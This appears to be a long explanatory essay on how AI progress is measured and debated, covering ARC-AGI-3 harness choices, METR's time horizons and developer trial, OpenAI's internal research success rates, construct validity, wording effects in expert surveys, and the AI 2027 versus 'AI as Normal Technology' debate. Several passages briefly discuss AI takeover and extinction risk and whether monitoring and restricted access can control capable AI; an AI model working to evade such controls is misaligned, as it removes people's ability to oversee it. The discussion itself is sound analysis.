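In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game and sends back the model's moves. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

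The choice of harness affects the score more than reasoning effort does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with no reasoning effort, 34 points more than its best score with the Standard harness. The better runs also cost less, about $19,000 for the 99.9% score compared with $26,000 for the 62.7%.

OpenAI had argued for such a set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly, and the company found that ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues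 that customers use its models with these features, so a test without them understates what customers get.

ARC Prize has good reasons for its choice. It wants to compare models from different companies under identical, minimal conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both scores with labels.

Comparing scores across harnesses can be misleading. TNW admits that it, like many others, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. When all three models used that harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. This is still very fast progress, so insisting on the stricter set-up helps a sceptic's case less than the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% might suggest.

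OpenAI and ARC Prize do not dispute what Astra did in either set-up, and their disagreement over its score ends once the harness is specified. What Astra's results in the games imply about other work is a separate question. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

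### The developers who were slower than they thought

METR itself produced the result that sceptics most often cite against its time horizons. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and split large jobs into pieces of an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they might have saved AI for the tasks that suit it, which would have made it look more helpful than it is.

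Tasks took 19% longer on average when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 40%. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

At about the same time, METR estimated that leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes. If a model can do half of all two-hour programming tasks by itself, it seems odd that it would slow a programmer down on tasks of that length.

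METR's explanation of its horizons resolves most of the contradiction. The professionals who set the human times had never seen the tasks, so METR says a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who already knows the project would be faster. The developers in the trial were working on their own projects. METR's test tasks are also self-contained and have clear goals, and its agents do worse on messier ones. In another study, METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is scored on overall quality instead of automatic tests alone, since code can pass every test and still need a lot of repair before maintainers will accept it.

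The two studies also measured different things. A time horizon measures what an agent can do alone, while the trial timed people working with AI, including any time they spent writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes. A model that finishes half of its tasks unaided could still slow a person down if its failures on the other half waste more time than its successes save.

So both results can be correct, and they no longer seem to contradict each other once METR's standards are clear. But the standards don't show how much AI helps an experienced developer now. To find out, METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. AI appeared to speed up the 10 who had taken part before by 18%, and the 47 newcomers by 4%. METR (2026) considers these data unreliable, mainly because many more developers than before refused to take part if they had to do some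 of their work without AI. The people who gain the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably underestimates the benefit.

Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, though METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. A critic who still cites the 19% slowdown as a description of current AI is relying on old evidence. The finding about the developers' beliefs may be less outdated, because it is a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, whichever tools they use.

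### Success rates on companies' own research

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents complete real research tasks inside the company. The latest, from November, are in *Research acceleration* (2026). The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

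Optimists can point out that the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. Sceptics can point to the gap between these results and METR's. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, less than a tenth of Astra's 50% horizon of about a working week on METR's new tasks.

The gap is wider at 80% success. The technology writer Ramez Naam made the comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks. Estimates that extend METR's earlier trend to newer models are 41 and 33 times as long. (Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, somewhat more than METR's 3 hours 6 minutes.)

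Part of this gap comes from which people the AI is compared with. Naam says a specialist might do a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. If so, a tenfold difference could be a matter of definition, and the rest would reflect how much messier real research is than a test. Nobody has properly separated these two causes. Researchers could do so by asking OpenAI's staff to complete METR's tasks, or METR's contractors to complete some of OpenAI's.

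The trend on real work is also uncertain. Naam argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's own success rates rose, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. The agents have improved less than the figures suggest if researchers have learned which tasks suit them, but more if researchers now hand over harder tasks of the same length.

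The researchers themselves value the agents highly. When OpenAI surveyed them on what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. But these trades were hypothetical, and the developers in METR's study were also confident that AI was helping them.

Even people who have seen a company's internal evidence can find it hard to interpret. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026, after Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it.

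The factual question of how much AI speeds up real research therefore remains after everyone has stated their standards. AI companies could do a lot to answer it.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A mathematics exam with long, difficult sentences may partly measure reading. Tests of AI raise the same problem when people treat a score on certain problems as a measure of "reasoning" or "intelligence". As early as May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that people were treating METR's first chart as proof that AGI would arrive within five years, although the study shows little about AGI.

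In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a broad case against reading too much into test scores. Most of her objections are about construct validity, though she does not use the term.

One reason to doubt a high test score is that the model may have seen the questions during training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had memorised some answers. Another is that a high score is weak evidence of how a model will do when the questions change slightly. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The answer is 190 whatever their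 size, yet all the models they tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals.

A model can also be right for the wrong reason. In 2018, researchers described a network that recognised cancerous skin lesions very accurately but relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant lesions. The network scored well on those photographs, but it might have been less accurate at a hospital that photographed every lesion without a ruler.

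Mitchell adds that exams designed for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI. A law graduate who passes the bar exam has not memorised much of the internet, so passing is better evidence of wider legal ability in a graduate than in a model. Jobs also consist of more than separate tasks. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training new ones. Ten years later, Mitchell says, AI has replaced no radiologists, and there is a shortage of them.

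Some of her examples apply better than others to the newest models. GPT-4 and the skin-lesion network are old, and memorisation cannot easily explain success at unfamiliar games. Astra had to discover the rules of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games as it played, and needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. OpenAI also cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in a game released after the model's training data ended. But these results don't count against her point about jobs, because a game still has fixed rules and a clear way to win.

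Her critics can reply that several measures, built by different people in different ways, are rising together. One faulty test might give a false impression of progress, but all of them are less likely to err in the same direction. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for such a pattern in other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Its data were often poorer than the original study's, but it found similar exponential trends, with very different horizons from one field to another. ARC-AGI-3 scores have also risen, and so have the success rates on OpenAI's own research.

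This reply is strong evidence that some real ability is improving. It is weaker evidence of improvement at work that is hard to score, because most of these measures depend on tasks with a clear right answer. Those are the tasks that Karpathy says AI companies can most easily train for, so many scores could rise together while other abilities lag. OpenAI's figures are less open to this objection because the tasks come from actual research. But the company produced the figures itself, and they show lower success rates than METR's tests would suggest.

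Mitchell and her critics are therefore arguing partly about words and partly about facts. They could stop arguing about whether high scores amount to "intelligence" if they named the abilities they had in mind. They would still disagree about how well those scores predict performance in a job, which people can measure.

In its November update, METR tried to do so for a few tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. The results fit Mitchell's view better than the view that progress on checkable tasks carries over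 readily to everything else, but a few tasks at one date can't show how quickly models are improving at such work. The reply to Mitchell will be much stronger if METR's staff start to find the models' designs useful over the next year, while her own case will be much stronger if horizons keep doubling and the designs remain useless.

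## How far the wording of a question changes an expert's answer

Most people learn what AI researchers expect through surveys, which reduce thousands of answers to one date or percentage. If a small change in wording can move the date by decades, some apparent disagreements between experts may come only from differences between questionnaires. The best evidence comes from surveys that randomly assign respondents to different wordings, as Tversky and Kahneman did in their study of choices about an imaginary disease.

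### The survey of 2023

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, from autumn 2023. The team invited people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part.

About 15% of those invited to take part in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) replied. A reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. This could bias the overall level of the answers. It matters less for comparisons between wordings, because the team assigned the wordings at random, so the groups should be alike apart from the question they read.

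Each person asked about timing gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points to get a probability for every year, then averaged each year's probabilities across people. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%. If one respondent gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%, the headline date is 2040, although neither thinks the chance by then is 50%.

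### Every task or every occupation

The largest gap was between answers to two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything. One group of 1,714 respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 estimated the date of "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

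The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047. The date for a 50% chance of machines doing every occupation was 69 years later, in 2116.

The order of the two dates is odd, and so is the gap between them. An occupation is either one large task or a collection of smaller ones, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, and they do not know the cause.

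One possible explanation for the 69-year gap is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or an economic collapse could therefore consistently give a later date for occupations. But this could explain a gap that large only if many researchers thought such a disruption very likely.

The questions before the main one also differed. People in the occupations group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to go. Having just thought of a hard case, they may have given a later date for the whole set. (Their most common suggestions were jobs in computing and mathematics, where AI has since improved fastest.)

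Some respondents may also have read the two words differently. "Task" can suggest something narrow and well specified, or purely mental work, while "occupation" can suggest physical work and vague responsibilities. Others may have overlooked the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes the same mistake, describing the occupations estimate as one that requires economic deployment. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, but the researchers checked it, so the instruction is evidently easy to miss.

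If the preceding questions alone moved the answers, the gap is a framing effect. If respondents took "task" and "occupation" to mean different things, they were forecasting different events, and both dates could be right. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it had no question about how respondents understood the terms.

### A fixed year or a fixed probability

A second experiment in the same survey is easier to interpret because both versions are about the same event. Half of the respondents estimated the probability that machines could do every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone who believes there is a 50% chance within 20 years can report this in either format.

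The question format made a large difference. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance on machines doing every task within 17 years. For those who were given years and asked for probabilities, the figure was 34 years. Fixed years had led to later dates in the earlier surveys too. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Their headline date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of about 2040 and 2057.

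*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives an example from a question about when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. Among respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities, the median probability that machines could do this by 2043 was 50%. When others were given probabilities and asked for years, about 85% of them said the probability would reach 50% by 2043.

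Psychologists would call this a framing effect, and it is hard to explain if the respondents already had a precise forecast in mind. Many of them probably worked out an answer when they saw the question, starting from the number it contained.

### One set of answers, three headlines

The analyst's choices also affect the estimate. Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations, took the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the average, and arrived at an estimate of 2073 for full automation. The same survey can therefore support a headline of 2047, 2073 or 2116. He is confident that analysts should show the range of opinion, but has very little confidence that the median is better than the average. He also found that the press and other researchers had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations.

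The 2116 date is especially uncertain because it relies on extrapolation. Respondents who were given fixed years answered the occupations question only up to 2073, and their median probability for that year was 10%. The rest of each person's curve comes from a gamma distribution, which always rises to 100% eventually, even if the respondent thinks full automation may never be possible.

The gap is not entirely due to extrapolation. Some respondents were given fixed probabilities and chose the dates themselves, so their answers required no fitted curve. Their median time to a 50% chance was 20 years when the question was about tasks and 70 years when it was about occupations.

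### The survey published in 2026

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, well before the AI agents of 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on.

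| Survey conducted in | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has narrowed but remains unexplained. Both dates have moved earlier each time, and this trend is more trustworthy than any single date in the table because the wording stayed nearly the same. In 2023, even the fixed-years format, which tends to produce later dates, yielded a forecast of 34 years until machines do every task, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. Sarma and colleagues also find that forecasts have moved earlier under several definitions of advanced AI, though by very different amounts.

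Estimates of the risk of catastrophe also depend on whether one reports the median or the average. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

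### Three scenarios for 2030

Another dispute over wording concerns the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and combine forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, FRI's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. One early question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by the end of 2030. The economists' survey discussed later also uses three scenarios.

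In *Introducing LEAP*, FRI reported that the average expert saw a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of rapid progress, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and outcompete any human software engineer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the survey question did not support these figures.

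The critic's main objection is that the slow scenario already contains a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents could not choose stagnation. The critic suspects an anchoring effect, in which the options offered influence people's answers, so that moderate progress seems like the sensible middle.

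The software part of the slow scenario looks less ambitious now that METR's estimates for the best agents exceed eight hours, at least on self-contained tasks. The robots may take longer. The critic noted in December 2025 that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

An author of the FRI report, speaking personally, replied in the comments that the question asked which scenario would match best, so a panelist who expected stagnation could choose the slow one. The author trusted the panelists to understand this, and argued that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Some people had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. That complaint suggests that the answers mix opinions about future progress with opinions about what AI can already do, which weakens its value as a defence of the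 question.

The reply is persuasive about the logic of the question but doesn't rule out anchoring, because sophisticated people can be anchored too. FRI could test for it by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with almost no progress. The author said that LEAP includes experiments on framing, with results to follow.

The critic's other complaint is about arithmetic, and the institute changed its report on this point. The question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how probable each scenario was. A predicted share of the vote is not generally a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote may imply a much higher chance of winning.

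Suppose a panelist sees a 10% chance that progress is clearly rapid, in which case 90% of the panel would choose "rapid". Otherwise progress is moderate, and 15% of the panel would still choose "rapid". The panelist would then expect about 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%). That answer would match the published figure, even though the panelist gives rapid progress only a 10% chance.

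The two quantities are equal when all the voters are sure to agree and the forecaster reports an average. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) author defended the method by arguing that a future vote lets the institute score forecasts and so reward accuracy. FRI had nevertheless reworded the result by early December 2025. It now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) describes a later wave in which the institute also asked about the timing of the rapid scenario.

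### One in 20 or one in 15 million

To show how much wording can matter, the critic cites another FRI survey, from 2023, on human extinction by 2100. When respondents had to answer with a percentage, their median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they had to fill in "1 in X" and saw examples of other probabilities, such as the chance of being struck by lightning, their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

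The FRI author replied that this is mainly a problem of measuring very small probabilities, which differs from the usual problem of phrasing a question. The reply has some merit, because a respondent who thinks the chance is one in ten million has to write 0.00001%, and many people would probably write 1% or 0.1% instead. The second version also changed both the format and the examples, and examples of rare events may lower answers just as a percentage format raises them. The critic doesn't say whether the respondents were experts, so we can't tell from the post how far AI researchers' answers would shift.

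The result is still a good reason to be careful with low estimates of the chance of extinction, because a researcher who answers 1% may mean a serious danger or almost none. It is a weaker reason to dismiss high estimates. According to Portfolio, 26% of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave at least a 25% chance of the worst outcomes, and people who choose a number that large are probably not trying to express a tiny probability.

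### Disagreement among people who read the same question

None of these experiments shows that experts disagree only because of wording. They compare the typical answers of groups that read different questions. To see how much the experts disagree with each other, one has to look at the spread within a group that read the same question. Adamczewski published the raw answers for 2023, in which respondents differed enormously:

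| Question in the 2023 survey | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance that machines can do every task | 20 | 7 to 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 70 | 20 to 200 |
| Chance that machines can do every task within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Chance that machines can do every occupation within 20 years | 2% | 0% to 30% |

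Experts' estimates of the time until machines do every task differ by a factor of about two depending on whether the question gives years and asks for probabilities, or gives probabilities and asks for years. Among people who read the same version of that question, the longest estimate in the middle 70% is about seven times the shortest. Answers to different questions also overlap. The median answer for tasks was 20 years, and at least 15% of those asked about occupations gave 20 years or less.

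Researchers also disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe, even when they answer the same question. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) compared the answers of the 1,321 researchers who were asked the general question in 2023 with those of 241 language models given the same wording. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% for the researchers, but only from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models. Kauk thinks the models are plausibly repeating an average of what people have written, and warns that they may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. A survey's median can give the same false impression if people read it without the spread.

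However, respondents can still interpret the same wording differently. One may count it as disempowerment if people willingly let AI make most decisions, while another may think only of a violent takeover. Part of the spread in answers could therefore still come from different standards for what counts as disempowerment. Some of it may also be noise. If people make up a number when they see the question, the same researcher might answer 20 years one day and 40 a few days later.

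Sarma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. They report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Survey respondents may not realise how far apart they are. When AI Impacts asked some of them in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical researcher about when machines will do every task, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

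A survey could measure how much of the spread in answers comes from wording and how much from noise. It would ask the same people about both tasks and occupations, ask what they took each word to include, and repeat the questions a few weeks later. Researchers could estimate the effect of wording from how much respondents revised their answers after noticing an inconsistency, and the noise from how much answers changed between the two rounds. If answers still ranged from 4% to 75% among people who agreed on the definitions and stood by their numbers, the remaining disagreement would be about evidence or inference.

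## The view that experts agree on capability and differ on its effects

AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do people's work, but not when employers would use them for it. Experts who agree on the first question may still disagree on the second. For example, two experts might both expect AI to be able to do an accountant's job by 2030, while one expects most accountants to be out of work by 2032 and the other by 2060. They would disagree about facts, but mostly facts about companies, laws and habits.

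People often illustrate this disagreement with two works from April 2025. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy gradually. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others describe a future in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people.

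### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into stages, and they think each stage has its own speed limit. Invention produces new methods, such as LLMs, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of an LLM that leads to an AI code editor, which lets individuals make simple apps, and eventually to software tailored to each user.

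Safety is one limit on the adoption of newer methods. They list about 50 kinds of decision in which organisations use machine learning to predict what an individual will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these uses rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, the company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the condition.

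Organisations also change slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap between having AI and relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

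The outside world also limits how quickly AI can learn. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but it took over two decades because developers could not safely put cars that drove badly on the roads to collect data. Much of what a company's staff know is not written down, and nobody can test a thousand drugs or economic policies on the public just to train a model.

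Narayanan and Kapoor think these limits would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They expect people to move to other tasks when AI takes over their current ones. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it.

None of this implies that AI is weak. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they were somewhat surprised by the surge of interest in their essay after GPT-5 disappointed people. They said that anyone persuaded by that disappointment had possibly misunderstood the thesis. Their scepticism differs from LeCun's, which is about what LLMs can do.

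### How automated research could remove the limits

*AI 2027* accepts much of this description for the present but expects it to stop being true. AI companies are trying to build AI that can do AI research. A better AI would do this research faster and help build a still better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will remain continuous but accelerate sharply around the time AI automates the research.

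How much research speeds up depends on what is left for people to do. A reader of the two teams' later joint essay asked about an AI that does 60–70% of research tasks, such as programming and running experiments, but still needs people for the creative ideas. Suppose the automated tasks took 70% of the researchers' time and AI now does them instantly. The remaining 30% takes as long as before, so research can go at most about 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3). If AI later learns to do the other 30% too, people's time no longer limits the speedup.

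Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks will then be outside the lab. AI that designs better AI would still need real-world data, and better designs would not make hospitals and companies adopt AI sooner. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. It also rejects the claim that people can keep AI safe through controls such as monitoring and restricted access without solving alignment, the problem of making AI act according to people's values. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop a very capable system from gaining dangerous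 power. Proponents of the superintelligence view, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose, doubt this and rely on alignment.

### The workshop that failed to find a disagreement

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted a workshop for members of the two teams. Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for near-term questions on which the teams strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. In November, both teams and Carlini published the essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk.

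Much of the essay depends on the term "strong AGI", which means AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, including learning, adapting to new situations and working with others, but faster and cheaper. Both teams say AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, though the *AI 2027* team thinks it might stop being one slightly before then. Both also say strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Such a system could move to a new task more easily than the people it replaced, so people could no longer count on finding other work.

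The two teams therefore largely agree about what would follow from a given level of capability, but they disagree about whether strong AGI is coming soon. At the time of the essay, Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, all two to four years later than their medians when they published *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

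The two teams draw the line between capability and effects in different places, so their dispute can sound as if it is about capability. Narayanan and Kapoor define strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment. They think nobody can create it in a laboratory by making LLMs larger, because it would have to learn from use in the real world. On their definition, slow adoption by hospitals and companies holds back capability itself. Someone who defines capability by laboratory tests would call the same delay an effect of diffusion. The two teams could remove this confusion by forecasting separately what AI will do in tests and in hospitals and offices.

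They still disagree about how far AI will overcome the limits. *AI 2027* treats some test scores as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor give those scores much less weight because they doubt the tests' construct validity.

### The shared predictions a year later

The joint essay contains predictions specific enough to check. By late November 2026, some had held up better than others:

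| Shared prediction | Date given | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may match or beat human experts on the existing benchmarks, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3 | 2027 or 2028 | Ahead of schedule on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness |
| AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Early 2029 | Overtaken in mathematics, on a natural reading |
| AI will not be able to work alone for long periods | Until strong AGI | Doubtful for some software tasks |
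| People will still do most jobs | Early 2029 | Holding |
| AI may still sometimes fail badly at tasks such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Open |

The prediction about science has fared worst. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, and the company's October manuscripts included many more results with computer-checked proofs. The teams could reply that people chose the problems, or that "science" means work with experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also implies that AI should succeed early in mathematics, which needs no drug trials or customers. But the prediction they and the *AI 2027* team signed makes no exception for mathematics.

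Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves reported evidence against the prediction about working alone. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $917. Writing with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the code or checked whether the agents had copied it. They still counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

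The two men still think their framework fits the evidence. In a July talk in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called it correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Recursive self-improvement could be one, but he said he was not losing sleep over it.

Kapoor and Narayanan have also clarified that their argument about jobs doesn't cover deliberate misuse. The writer Derek Thompson accepted their account of the labour market, partly because American unemployment remained below 5%, but not their relative calm about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied that their views on misuse depend on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what society does to strengthen its defences. Attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so the slow diffusion that casts doubt on forecasts of mass unemployment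 is no reason to expect few attacks.

### A survey that asks about capability and effects separately

Two small teams can't show how experts in general are divided. Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour. Even so, only about 2.5% of the invited economists and AI experts ended up in the sample. The team reweighted the economists' answers because younger and European economists were more likely to take part.

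Respondents read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, much like those in FRI's LEAP surveys. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and can run a robot in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do, even if regulation or habit delays its use. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

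On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. They then forecast economic growth both overall, with all their uncertainty about AI taken into account, and on the assumption that AI progress is rapid. The table gives each group's median forecast for annual growth in American GDP:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
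|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The typical economist expects AI to improve a great deal but the economy to grow only slightly faster than its average of about 2.4% over the past five years. The economists most often explained this by saying that new technologies spread slowly, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

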